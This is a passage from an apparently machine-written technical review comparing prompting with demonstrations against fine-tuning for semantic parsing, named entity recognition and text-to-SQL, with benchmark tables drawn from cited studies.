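|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.3% | 31.9% | – |
| Sentence embeddings | 48.7% | 54.7% | 67.8% |
| Shared words (BM25) | 52.9% | 65.4% | – |
| Learned retriever | 64.2% | 76.3% | – |
| Token coverage, each example alone | – | 72.5% | 72.0% |
| Token coverage, whole set | – | 75.7% | 72.2% |

Token coverage matched the learned retriever on SMCalFlow without any training, and it adapted better to stronger models. On average across a range of parsing tests, including many with new combinations, the learned retriever scored 38.3% and token coverage 35.8% with GPT-Neo, the model whose probabilities were used to train the retriever. With Codex, the learned retriever scored 58.5% and token coverage 70.3%.

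With GPT-4o-mini, choosing examples by token coverage scored about four points higher than choosing them by sentence embeddings on MTOP, and seven points higher on ATIS. These gains are useful but small compared with the 48 to 60 points gained from a larger pool.

Choosing examples as a set for coverage can also hurt performance. On a sentiment task, GPT-Neo scored 90.9% with examples ranked individually by token coverage, but 61.5% with examples chosen as a set by the same measure, well below the 86.9% from random choice. Gupta, Gardner and Singh note that the set method can select less relevant examples to cover more of the words, and that it can only cover what the text states explicitly. Unlike a calendar request, a film review doesn't split into parts that each need their own demonstration.

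### A small pool, prompted or trained

Whether prompting or training makes better use of a small pool of labelled examples can depend on retrieval. In *kNN-ICL*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) built pools with at most ten examples of each intent or slot from TOPv2, a dataset of requests to assistants. They compared Codex, prompted with ten demonstrations, with RINE, a parser designed for this kind of task and trained on the same pools.

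| System | Navigation | Reminders | Alarms | Weather | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE, trained | 42.3% | 36.9% | 32.1% | 32.5% | 35.9% |
| Codex, random demonstrations | 18.8% | 30.5% | 45.1% | 45.7% | 35.0% |
| Codex, similar demonstrations | 35.7% | 41.4% | 57.6% | 53.4% | 47.0% |

Codex and the trained model were level on average with random demonstrations, and Codex led by 11 points with similar ones. The trained model still did better on navigation, which has many nested requests. The other trained model, CodeT5, averaged under 10%, so the choice of trained model mattered more in this comparison than the choice of demonstrations.

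Zhao and colleagues also looked for a way to use the labelled examples that don't fit in the prompt. Their system stores every point in every labelled parse, together with the token that came next. As the model writes, the system finds the stored points most like the current one and mixes their next tokens into the model's own prediction:

$$p(y_t) = \lambda\, p_{\text{neighbours}}(y_t) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}(y_t)$$

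This raised GPT-NeoX's average score from 8.3% to 14.5%. The gain can't all be attributed to the mixing, because the improved system also used similar demonstrations while the baseline used random ones. The mixing also requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services such as Codex didn't offer.

### Choosing which examples to label

A developer who can label only 16 or 64 requests has to choose which ones. *VERB-ICL*, the method of Bai and colleagues, adapts token coverage to this choice. It treats all the unlabelled requests as one very long request and greedily picks the examples that best cover its tokens. To save memory, it keeps only ten tokens from each request.

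The method helped most when few examples were labelled. On MTOP, GPT-4o-mini scored 21.4% with 16 examples chosen this way, compared with 11.9% with 16 random ones and 24.7% with 64 random ones. On GeoQuery, the method beat random selection with 16 labelled examples (35.5% vs. 23.0%) but not with 64 (53.1% vs. 53.7%), perhaps because 64 random questions already cover much of a small domain.

Several older selection methods did no better than choosing examples at random. Su and colleagues' method, which selects representative sentences by comparing their embeddings, scored 42.6% on ATIS with 64 labels, while random selection scored 42.5% with the same retriever. Picking the longest requests scored 37.6%, even though long requests contain more to learn from. Coverage scored 48.7% with examples half as long.

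The experiment assumes that the developer already has thousands of unlabelled requests like those users will send. Bai and colleagues simulated this by hiding the labels of existing training sets. A developer whose new assistant has no users yet would have to write requests or pay people to invent them. The chosen examples would then cover the invented requests, which may differ from the real ones.

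### Notes on past mistakes

The second half of *VERB-ICL* adds written advice to the labelled examples. For each example, the system hides the answer and has the model parse the input with demonstrations from the rest of the pool. If the parse is wrong, GPT-4.1 compares it with the correct answer and writes a sentence or two on how to handle similar cases. This note stays with the example and appears in the prompt whenever the retriever picks that example.

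In one medical sentence, the model failed to mark "breast and breast - ovarian cancer" as a disease. The resulting note was an instruction to treat a disease name with several parts as a single entity. A human annotator might get the same instruction from a guideline.

The table shows what the two halves of the method added on ATIS for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model from March 2026.

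| Labelled pool | GPT-4o-mini, 16 labels | GPT-4o-mini, 64 labels | GPT-5.4-mini, 16 labels | GPT-5.4-mini, 64 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 27.3% | 42.5% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| Chosen by coverage | 34.4% | 48.7% | 45.9% | 58.7% |
| Chosen by coverage, with notes | 39.3% | 53.0% | 46.0% | 59.7% |

Choosing the examples well helped GPT-5.4-mini even more than the older GPT-4o-mini. The notes, however, added at most one point for GPT-5.4-mini, compared with four or five for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4.1 wrote the notes for both models and may have had less of an advantage over the newer one. Results with weaker note writers fit this explanation. On ATIS with 64 labels, GPT-4o-mini's score rose by only one point when it used its own notes.

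The newer model also didn't make up for a small pool. With 64 well-chosen labels and notes, GPT-5.4-mini was still about 16 points behind GPT-4o-mini with the full pool of 4,000.

Bai and colleagues varied the design of the notes and found that showing the model the correct answer mattered most. When the model had to criticise its own output without seeing that answer, the notes had no measurable benefit on ATIS or the disease dataset. Placing each note beside its demonstration, instead of listing the notes at the top of the prompt, helped on the disease dataset (71.3 versus 67.7) but made no clear difference on ATIS.

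A note didn't have to fix the original mistake to be useful. With 64 labels from MTOP, GPT-4.1 wrote 53 notes, and only 16 of them led the model to the right answer on the example they came from. But keeping only the notes that passed this test gave lower scores than keeping all of them in 10 of 12 comparisons. The notes for 64 labels on the disease dataset cost 16 cents, far less than paying annotators for the labels would.

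### Conventions that a model can't guess

Most of the errors that remain with a small pool are structural. With 64 randomly chosen labelled examples, structural errors made up 81% of GPT-4o-mini's errors on ATIS and 86% on MTOP. An output with both a wrong structure and a wrong value counts as structural, which makes the category somewhat larger.

Better examples and notes reduced structural errors by 19% on ATIS and 22% on MTOP. Value errors on MTOP rose from 104 to 151, mostly because of how errors are counted. A parse with both the wrong intent and the wrong name in a slot counts as a structural error, so correcting only the intent turns it into a value error.

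The notation of ATIS shows why structure is so hard to guess. Suppose a traveller asks for the earliest flight from Boston to Denver on Monday, May 3rd. Following the pattern of a real example that Bai and colleagues give, the answer would be:

```
(argmin $0 (and (flight $0)
                (from $0 boston:ci) (to $0 denver:ci)
                (day $0 monday:da) (day_number $0 3:dn)
                (month $0 may:mn))
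           (departure_time $0))
```

The symbol `$0` stands for the flight, and `argmin` picks the one with the earliest departure time. A programmer could understand this formula immediately but would be very unlikely to write it unaided. Someone had to decide that a city takes the suffix `:ci`, that a date becomes three separate conditions, and that "earliest" refers to departure and not arrival. Other choices would be just as sensible, but an answer that used them would fail exact match and probably fail to run.

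The notes on past mistakes provide some evidence of how specific these conventions are. Bai and colleagues sorted them by hand into concrete rules and general advice. Concrete rules made up 80% of the notes for MTOP, 73% for GeoQuery, 30% for ATIS, and at most 13% for each of the three extraction datasets.

Conventions can come from a grammar or documentation as well as from labelled examples. On Overnight, where a hand-written grammar already contained most of the conventions, Shin and colleagues raised GPT-3's score by only eight points when they enlarged the pool from 20 examples to 200. Zhao and colleagues found that descriptions of the assistant's functions raised Codex's score on navigation requests from 19.2% to 26.4% with random demonstrations, and from 36.0% to 39.2% with similar ones. The descriptions didn't help two weaker models, and often lowered their scores. For Codex, documentation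 therefore replaced some of the benefit of similar demonstrations, but not all of it.

### Do the answers in the demonstrations have to be correct?

In a well-known experiment, wrong labels in the prompt hardly mattered. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six language models 16 demonstrations each on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, then replaced every label with a random one from the allowed set, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy typically fell by no more than five points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

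The models still performed worse without demonstrations. Min and colleagues found that the demonstrations helped by showing which labels were available, what the inputs looked like and how to lay out an answer. When the models had to generate the label, replacing the labels in the demonstrations with random English words lowered their scores by 5 to 16 points. A model that can already tell praise from complaint needs to learn only that the two answers are "positive" and "negative", and examples with those labels assigned at random show this as well as correctly labelled ones do.

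Later work has qualified this result. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) argues that correct labels matter a great deal on some tasks, which the averages hide, and Min and colleagues themselves report a drop of nearly 14 points on one set of financial sentences. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) found that models given wrong labels still followed the format and kept to the label set, but became much worse at telling the labels apart. That ability had accounted for only a small part of the benefit of demonstrations.

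The labels in the prompt can strongly affect a model's answers. In *In-Context Fixation* (2026), six models of up to 8 billion parameters fell to 12% accuracy or less when all the demonstrations had the same label. When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave 42% to 67% of their probability to those words, which a sensible learner would have ignored. If something similar happens in semantic parsing, a model will tend to choose functions from its demonstrations even when the request needs a different one. That would be another reason to choose demonstrations that cover every part of the request.

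Min and colleagues didn't test tasks that require longer outputs. They guessed that correct answers in the prompt might be unnecessary there too, but warned that prompting may fail on a task whose mapping from input to output the model hasn't already learned. Semantic parsing into an arbitrary notation is one such task.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, tested generation directly, and GeoQuery was one of their datasets. They corrupted up to 60% of the answers in the labelled pool in two ways. Some pools contained plausible but wrong answers written by GPT-4. Others contained answers taken from an entirely different task. These are the scores for Llama 2 7B:

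| Demonstrations | All answers correct | 60% plausible but wrong | 60% from another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 28.0 | 26.3 | 14.1 |
| Most similar to the question | 44.2 | 34.9 | 10.0 |

The last column shows the largest drop, but it isn't a fair test of the claim about random labels, because an answer from another task removes the query language from the demonstration altogether. Min and colleagues always used labels from the right set, so the middle column is closer to their experiment. Plausible wrong answers lower the score by less than two points when the demonstrations are random, so the original finding nearly holds even for database queries, but they lower it by more than nine when the demonstrations are similar.

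Copying probably explains the difference. A demonstration similar to the new question often contains the structure that the question needs, so the model copies it, including any mistake. A random demonstration rarely contains that structure, so the model loses little if it is wrong. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in classification, where wrong labels barely hurt performance when the demonstrations were random but did significant damage when they were similar to the input. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) likewise found that random labels did little harm when no demonstration resembled the input. The effect of a wrong answer therefore depends on the retriever as well as the task. Min and colleagues drew their demonstrations at random, which is the setting where mistakes matter least.

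The GPT-4 answers may also have been only slightly wrong. A query with one mistaken condition still shows the correct function names and bracket structure, so 34.9 probably overestimates how well a parser would do with seriously wrong labels.

Adding demonstrations doesn't make up for errors in them. Gao and colleagues found that when some of the demonstrations in the pool were wrong, prompts with eight demonstrations generally did worse than prompts with two. On classification, *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) found that the performance gap between prompts with correct labels and those with incorrect labels tended to widen as the number of demonstrations grew to 40.

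A developer who relies on a good retriever therefore has more reason to check the labels, and can automate some of the checking. Gao and colleagues used the model to measure how surprising each selected example was compared with its four nearest neighbours in the pool. If an example was unusually surprising, they replaced it with a neighbour that wasn't. On GeoQuery with similar demonstrations, this raised the score from 10.0 to 24.4 when 60% of the answers came from another task, but only from 34.9 to 37.7 when the same share were plausible but wrong. Plausible mistakes are harder for the model to detect, and a tired annotator or another language model is also more likely to make them.

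## Can hundreds of examples in the prompt match a trained model at finding named entities?

Bai and colleagues found that a small pool of labelled examples hurts named entity recognition, tested on disease names (NCBI) and tweets (TweetNER7), less than it hurts semantic parsing. Their prompts held only eight demonstrations, but newer models can fit hundreds. According to *AdapShot* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues began the systematic study of such many-shot prompting in 2024. With 500 demonstrations, large models have matched a BERT model trained on thousands of sentences, but that BERT model was weaker than it should have been, and better-trained models still lead on the best-known benchmark.

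### Tagging a sentence by rewriting it

A trained tagger such as BERT doesn't generate text. It gives every token one of a few tags, which mark whether the token begins an entity, continues one or lies outside. A prompted model has to write its answer, so Zhang and colleagues had it copy the sentence and wrap each entity in XML-style tags:

```
Canada 's were the worst performing bonds .
=> <entity type="location">Canada</entity> 's were the worst performing bonds .
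```

A program converts the result back into labelled spans. Zhang and colleagues scored these by span F1, so marking "novelist Toni Morrison" instead of "Toni Morrison" counts as an error.

Where a span starts and ends often depends on what the annotators decided. One dataset may include "the" in a book title while another leaves it out, and a model can't tell which to do from the sentence alone. Zhang and colleagues saw models struggle with span boundaries in literary and scientific text, for example over long modifiers in the names of chemical compounds. Adding demonstrations helped more than rewording the instructions. Generating the answer from left to right makes boundaries harder to get right, because the model has to place the opening tag before writing the entity and can't move it afterward.

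Near misses, where a model extracts almost the right string, are common enough that Brinner, Cimiano and colleagues (2026), in *NER-D*, scored their 13 German datasets twice, once requiring exact matches and once accepting almost identical strings. Trained models make these errors too. Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, describe one from a fine-tuned model with 70 billion parameters. The annotators had marked 真皮浅層 (the superficial dermis) as a single tissue entity, but the model split it into "dermis", a tissue, and "superficial layer", a spatial concept.

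### Prompting without demonstrations

In 2023, prompted models were far behind fine-tuned ones. *DiZiNER* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) lists a result from that year in which ChatGPT, given instructions but no demonstrations, scored 52.5 on CoNLL-2003, while a fine-tuned BERT scored 92.4. CoNLL-2003 is a collection of news stories with four entity types: people, organisations, locations and miscellaneous. GPT-5 mini, a 2025 model, scored 81.8 without demonstrations, so newer models have closed much of the gap on these familiar types.

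Prompted models do far worse with an unfamiliar labelling scheme. Han and colleagues used Japanese case reports labelled with 113 categories that distinguish, for example, a patient's condition from another person's. Without demonstrations, the best of 11 open models scored 33.7, even on a lenient measure that accepted a span if it contained the reference span or lay inside it. Two BERT models trained on 1,672 sentences scored about 84. Forcing valid JSON with only the permitted labels changed the scores of seven models by at most 1.4 points, so malformed output was not the main problem. The two models that reason in writing before they answer lost accuracy when the constraint also covered their reasoning.

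### From five demonstrations to five hundred

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3.1. Besides CoNLL-2003, they used MIT-Movie and MIT-Restaurant, which have 12 and 8 specialised entity types, and WNUT 2017, a set of social media posts. They either used one random set of demonstrations for every test sentence or retrieved the most similar training sentences for each one, based on shared words (BM25).

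The table gives span F1 for GPT-4o, for a BERT model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on the full training sets, and for the best trained systems they list.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, 5 random | GPT-4o, 100 random | GPT-4o, 500 random | GPT-4o, 500 retrieved | BERT, all training data | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-Movie | 63.8 | 65.9 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| MIT-Restaurant | 66.7 | 72.3 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 78.8 | 79.6 |
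| CoNLL-2003 | 76.3 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 91.1 | 87.9 | 94.3 |
| WNUT 2017 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 50.3 | 52.8 |

With 500 random demonstrations, GPT-4o beat this BERT on all four datasets. On CoNLL-2003, GPT-4o used 500 labelled sentences, while BERT was trained on 14,041. The difference in labelled data was much smaller on WNUT 2017, where the training set has only 1,000 sentences.

Zhang and colleagues also write that around 100 demonstrations are enough to match a supervised model. That holds on WNUT 2017 and on MIT-Movie, where GPT-4o passed BERT with five demonstrations. But on MIT-Restaurant, the best score in their detailed results with 100 random demonstrations was DeepSeek-V3's 75.8, three points behind BERT.

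Retrieval made the most difference when the prompt was short. With five demonstrations on CoNLL-2003, DeepSeek-V3 scored 69.7 when they were chosen at random and 84.0 when they were retrieved. With 500, the scores were 88.2 and 91.0. But retrieval selects from the whole labeled training set, so only the random-selection results show how the model performs with fewer labels.

Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, also improved as the prompt grew, but with 500 random demonstrations they beat BERT only on MIT-Movie. On WNUT 2017 they scored 35.6 and 33.2, about 15 to 17 points below a trained model a small fraction of their size.

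### How strong was the trained rival?

The BERT baseline looks weak. Its 87.9 on CoNLL-2003 is 4.5 points below the BERT score that Kim and Yoon list, and none of the prompted models reached that higher score, even with 500 retrieved demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues used the same settings on every dataset and trained BERT for five passes over the data. On WNUT 2017, with 16 sentences per batch, that is only about 310 parameter updates. More training might have raised the score.

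The best trained systems are a better test of the claim of parity, which holds against them on three of the four datasets. GPT-4o with 500 random demonstrations beat them on MIT-Movie and WNUT 2017, nearly matched them on MIT-Restaurant, and trailed them by 5.5 points on CoNLL-2003. Researchers have been refining systems for CoNLL-2003 for two decades, so the best trained score there is probably closer to what training can achieve than the best trained scores on the other three.

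Differences of a point or two mean little in this comparison. GPT-4o's recall figures on CoNLL-2003 are nearly all multiples of 1/462, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues tested it on a sample with 462 entities rather than on the full test set of 3,453 sentences. With a sample that small, recall alone has a margin of error of about three points. GPT-4o's 0.9-point lead over BERT on CoNLL-2003 is therefore best read as a tie, but its 11-point lead on MIT-Movie is not in doubt.

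### A student that beats its teacher

In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the prompted model only to produce training data, to avoid running a long prompt for every sentence. They used CrossNER, a collection of Wikipedia sentences from five fields (AI, literature, music, politics and science), each with its own entity types, such as "algorithm" or "musical instrument".

For each field, they gave DeepSeek-V3 a fixed set of 100 labelled sentences as demonstrations and had it label 2,000 more. Half of the new sentences resembled the demonstrations, and the other half were chosen at random. They then trained a BERT tagger on DeepSeek-V3's labels. In some runs they refined the labels first, using separate prompts to remove false entities, add missing ones and correct wrong types.

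| System | Mean F1, no refinement | Mean F1, with refinement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted directly | 79.4 | 81.9 |
| BERT, trained on DeepSeek-V3's labels | 83.0 | 84.8 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the student's lead of more than five points, 84.8 to 79.4, but only the student's score includes refinement. The student led by 3.6 points when neither score included refinement and by about three when both did.

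A student trained on a teacher's answers can do better than the teacher, most likely because training averages out the teacher's occasional mistakes, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test any explanation. In one sentence, DeepSeek-V3 labelled "regression analysis" as a field, although the annotators had called it a task. Suppose it does this in three sentences out of ten. BERT has to fit all ten with one set of parameters, so it will tend to learn the majority label and may then get all ten right. If DeepSeek-V3 made the mistake in seven sentences out of ten, BERT would learn the mistake instead.

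The student also has the advantage of learning from 2,000 sentences in the field, compared with the 100 in the teacher's prompt, and it can't miscopy a sentence because it only assigns tags. When DeepSeek-V3 labelled each doubtful sentence three times and the majority label was used, the student improved by only 0.7 points, perhaps because training had already averaged out much of the random error.

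The method needs few human labels. In the two fields where Zhang and colleagues varied the number of labelled sentences, the benefit levelled off at 75 to 100 human-labelled sentences and about 2,500 machine-labelled ones. They put the cost of human annotation in the AI field at about $43 per 100 sentences, compared with 41 cents for DeepSeek-V3. But the method needs a good teacher model, since students trained on labels from Qwen2.5-7B did far worse than those trained on labels from GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

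With only 100 human-labeled sentences per field, prompting scored slightly higher than training. GLiNER, a small model built for entity recognition, averaged 77.2 after fine-tuning on that many sentences, about two points below DeepSeek-V3 prompted directly. Training scored higher once the prompted model had supplied more training data.

### Fine-tuning the language model itself

The trained models compared so far have been small. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned eight larger open language models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a smaller set of added ones. Two of their four datasets, ACE 2005 and GENIA, contain nested entities. In the biomedical GENIA, for instance, the protein "PU.1" lies inside the DNA region "myeloid PU.1 binding site".

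| System | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes 5.0 | ACE 2005 | GENIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, prompted | 90.9 | 82.2 | 73.6 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 93.9 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 79.2 |
| BERT-MRC, fine-tuned | 93.0 | 91.1 | 86.9 | 83.8 |

BERT-MRC is a BERT system that treats each entity type as a question about the text. Fine-tuned Llama narrowly beat it on three datasets but trailed on GENIA, perhaps because general pretraining includes less molecular biology. Training Llama on CoNLL-2003 took 2.4 hours on one graphics card, about as long as training BERT-MRC.

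Fine-tuned Llama beat prompted GPT-3 in every comparison, by 3 to 15 points. But GPT-3 dates from 2020, and Zhan and colleagues prompted the newer open models with only five demonstrations, so their results don't test many-shot prompting. In the closest comparison, which is indirect, GPT-4o with 500 retrieved demonstrations scored 91.1 on CoNLL-2003, nearly three points below the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama.

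Brinner and colleagues compared prompting and LoRA fine-tuning in the same models. On texts about agriculture, Qwen3.5-9B scored 69.2 with five demonstrations and 85.7 after training on 581 sentences. On Wikipedia biographies, training on about 19,000 sentences raised Gemma 4 12B's score from 61.8 to 83.7. On court decisions, however, Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better with five demonstrations (42.7) than after fine-tuning (40.1). The 581 agriculture sentences might well fit in a modern prompt, so many-shot prompting could have closed part of that gap, but Brinner and colleagues didn't try it.

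Models that write out the entities can also have their answers cut off by a length limit, a problem taggers don't have. Han and colleagues found that the larger fine-tuned models scored 82 to 83, just below BERT, when their answers were limited to 900 tokens. The answers for about a fifth of the sentences hit that limit, and those sentences contained half of all the entities. With room for longer answers, the same models scored 88 to 91 and overtook BERT.

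### Output format and memorisation

Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned their models to produce five output formats. Applied to a sentence from CoNLL-2003, four of them look like this (the two JSON lists show only the last entity):

```
[Havel PER] praises [Czech MISC] native [Albright PER] as friend.
<PER>Havel</PER> praises <MISC>Czech</MISC> native <PER>Albright</PER> as friend.
{"text": "Albright", "label": "PER", "occurrence_index": 1}
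{"text": "Albright", "label": "PER", "start": 27, "end": 35}
```

The fifth format is JSON that groups the entities by type. On the two datasets without nesting, brackets averaged 91.9, XML 91.7, JSON with an occurrence number 91.2 and JSON grouped by type 90.8, but JSON with character positions averaged only 53.9. The models found the right entities but miscounted the characters. When Zhan and colleagues ignored the positions, that format's average on CoNLL-2003 rose from 61.6 to 92.4. A developer should therefore let a program locate the entity in the sentence.

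Zhan and colleagues also asked whether the models had memorised the answers, since CoNLL-2003 has long been public. If they had, five demonstrations should have been enough for the models to reproduce them, but the five-shot scores were far below those after fine-tuning. The gap was also large on CleanCoNLL, a corrected version that is unlikely to be in pretraining data because users have to rebuild it with a script.

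In a second test, they replaced the labels with arbitrary letters, so that the correct output began `<B>Havel</B> praises <D>Czech</D>`, and fine-tuned the models again. Average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points, so the models probably weren't reproducing memorized annotations. The test doesn't show how well the models would label unfamiliar names, because a model that learns from thousands of sentences that B means a person can still use what it already learned about Havel.

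Knowledge from pretraining can also cause errors. Wrong entity types made up 38% of fine-tuned Llama's errors on CoNLL-2003, compared with 29% for BERT-MRC. In "Permian cash prices", Llama labelled "Permian" as a location, which is reasonable, but the guidelines put adjectives formed from place names in the miscellaneous class. Llama also more often marked text that wasn't an entity, while nearly half of BERT-MRC's errors were entities it missed.

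### When more demonstrations hurt

Adding demonstrations can also lower accuracy. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) call this over-prompting in *The Few-shot Dilemma*. They gave seven models up to 160 demonstrations of sorting software requirements into functional ones (what a program must do) and non-functional ones (qualities such as speed or security). On the larger of their two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B peaked at roughly 5 to 20 demonstrations and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start.

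The pattern changed when the models had to choose among 12 classes. The two Llama models and Gemma declined steeply, but the GPT models held steady and DeepSeek-V3 was still improving at 160 demonstrations.

Two of the models that declined on the first task kept improving up to, or nearly up to, 500 demonstrations in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. On CoNLL-2003, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 50.8 with five random demonstrations to 79.6 with 500. Over-prompting therefore depends on the task as well as the model. A model that can already distinguish two classes gains little from a fiftieth example, which still makes the prompt longer, whereas in entity recognition the fiftieth sentence may show a new entity type or boundary rule. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues found that models peaked with fewer demonstrations when they relabelled one dataset to follow a newer industry standard, which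 they think was closer to what the models had learned in pretraining.

Long prompts have also hurt performance on other tasks. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), the gains levelled off at around 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of demonstrations, and scores fell as prompts approached the models' limit of a million tokens. On the reasoning problems in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), longer prompts helped at first, but accuracy eventually dropped below the level reached with no demonstrations. *AdapShot* cites work by Zou and colleagues in which models handled 64,000 tokens when they needed only the demonstrations most like the input, but some got worse at 16,000 when they had to learn from all the demonstrations.

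A developer can find the right number of examples by testing several prompt lengths on held-out labelled sentences. For entity recognition with a large model, Zhang and colleagues' results give little reason to use fewer than 500 examples, except the cost of processing such a long prompt.

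## How do prompted and trained models compare at writing database queries?

Text-to-SQL, the task of turning questions into database queries, should suit prompting better than most structured tasks because large models already write SQL, the standard query language, and a prompt can describe the whole database. The best prompted models now beat most trained ones, though they use tools and often no demonstrations. But the same model still scores a few points higher when trained than when only prompted, and a large model trained on about 2,500 carefully checked examples has matched the human score on corrected test questions.

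### One question and two tables

Suppose a bookseller wants to know how much a customer called Lucas Wyldbore spends on an average order. The database has a table of orders and a table of the items in each order:

```
orders(order_id, customer)
items(order_id, title, price)
```

This query, simplified from an example in Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (2026), finds the answer:

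```
SELECT AVG(total) FROM (
    SELECT SUM(items.price) AS total
    FROM orders JOIN items ON orders.order_id = items.order_id
    WHERE orders.customer = 'Lucas Wyldbore'
    GROUP BY orders.order_id)
```

The inner part matches items to orders, keeps Lucas's orders and adds up the prices in each one. The outer part averages those totals.

Demonstrations need to supply less information for database queries than for a task like MTOP, because the model has already learned SQL's syntax in pretraining and the schema lists the tables and columns it can use. A system can also run a draft query and revise it using the result or error message. The hard part is working out what the question means in this database. For example, a model asked for the average price of an order might average the prices of single items instead, and that query would run without an error.

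### From Spider to BIRD

Two benchmarks have dominated research on writing database queries. Spider, from 2018, has 10,181 questions about 200 databases. BIRD, from 2023, has 12,751 questions about 95 larger databases, with messy values taken from real sources. Both are mainly scored by execution accuracy, and both test models on databases that don't appear in the training set. BIRD has a public development set of 1,534 questions and a hidden test set of 1,789.

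Most BIRD systems also receive an expert's hint with each question, for instance that "sodium-free" means `sodium = 0`. Real users rarely supply such hints. On the benchmark's official page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, a 20-billion-parameter IBM model scores 67.9% with hints and 57.1% without them.

Trained parsers led on Spider until 2023, when two systems that prompted GPT-4 overtook them. DIN-SQL splits the work into steps, such as finding the relevant columns before writing the query. DAIL-SQL focuses on choosing demonstrations. Since the labelled examples concern other databases, it masks the words specific to each database before comparing questions, so that "How many singers are from France?" closely matches "How many players are from Spain?" It also drafts a query for the new question and favours examples whose queries resemble the draft. Like the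 learned retriever that Rubin and colleagues used on MTOP, this method finds demonstrations whose structure the model can reuse.

On BIRD, the lead changed hands several times:

| Entry | Date | Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | February 2023 | fine-tuned | 24.1% |
| Codex | February 2023 | prompted | 36.5% |
| GPT-4 | July 2023 | prompted | 54.9% |
| DIN-SQL with GPT-4 | August 2023 | prompted in steps | 55.9% |
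| CodeS-15B | October 2023 | fine-tuned | 60.4% |
| DAIL-SQL with GPT-4 | November 2023 | prompted with chosen demonstrations | 57.4% |
| MCS-SQL with GPT-4 | January 2024 | several prompts, then selection | 65.5% |

DIN-SQL and DAIL-SQL, the two systems that had won on Spider, added only one to three points to GPT-4's score here. CodeS-7B, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, beat both with a score of 59.3%.

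The top leaderboard score had reached 82% by August 2026, according to Thinking Machines, but many of the leading systems combine prompting with training. CHASE-SQL, for example, generates candidate queries with several prompting strategies and uses a trained model to choose between them. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported a score of 80.0% for Google's Gemini-SQL2, compared with about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Google hadn't published a paper on its system, so the source of that lead is unclear.

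### What one prompt can do

In *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested several open models on BIRD's development set, using the same prompt without demonstrations. He then showed the models the error message when a query failed to run and gave them up to two chances to repair the query.

| Model | One prompt | With repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 42.6% | 46.5% |
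| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 54.9% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.7% | 55.7% |

Increasing Qwen2.5-Coder from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised its score by nine points, but going from 14 to 32 billion raised it by only three. The 32-billion-parameter coding model did as well as a general model more than twice its size.

Repairing queries was the only technique that consistently helped, but it can't fix most of the errors. For 640 of the 672 questions that Qwen2.5-Coder 32B still got wrong, the query ran but returned the wrong result. Removing apparently irrelevant tables from the prompt never helped significantly, and it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by four points. Taking the most common result from five samples used about five times as many tokens and changed accuracy by about a tenth of a point.

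A better description of the database might have helped more. Beskorovainyi's prompts listed table and column names, but no data types, links between tables or sample values. *LuthorSQL* (Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026) cites another evaluation in which Qwen2.5-Coder 14B scored 61.5% with a more elaborate schema prompt, more than nine points higher than with Beskorovainyi's. The two evaluations may have differed in other ways too.

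Training makes a large difference for small models. OmniSQL-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B fine-tuned on 2.5 million synthetic examples, scored 62.6% when Memon and colleagues ran it. The original model scored 42.6% with Beskorovainyi's bare prompt and 50.9% with the more elaborate one.

### Prompting and training the same large model

The gap is much smaller for a newer and larger model. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, with retrieved demonstrations and a schema that included column meanings and typical values. They also gave it tools to run queries, summarise columns and search the stored values. They then trained the same model on questions from 69 other BIRD databases.

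| Gemma 4 31B | BIRD development set |
|---|---|
| Prompted, no tools | 69.7% |
| Prompted, with tools | 71.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with tools | 72.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, with tools | 73.7% |
| Both kinds of training, with tools | 74.3% |
| Both, with a vote over 16 samples | 74.8% |

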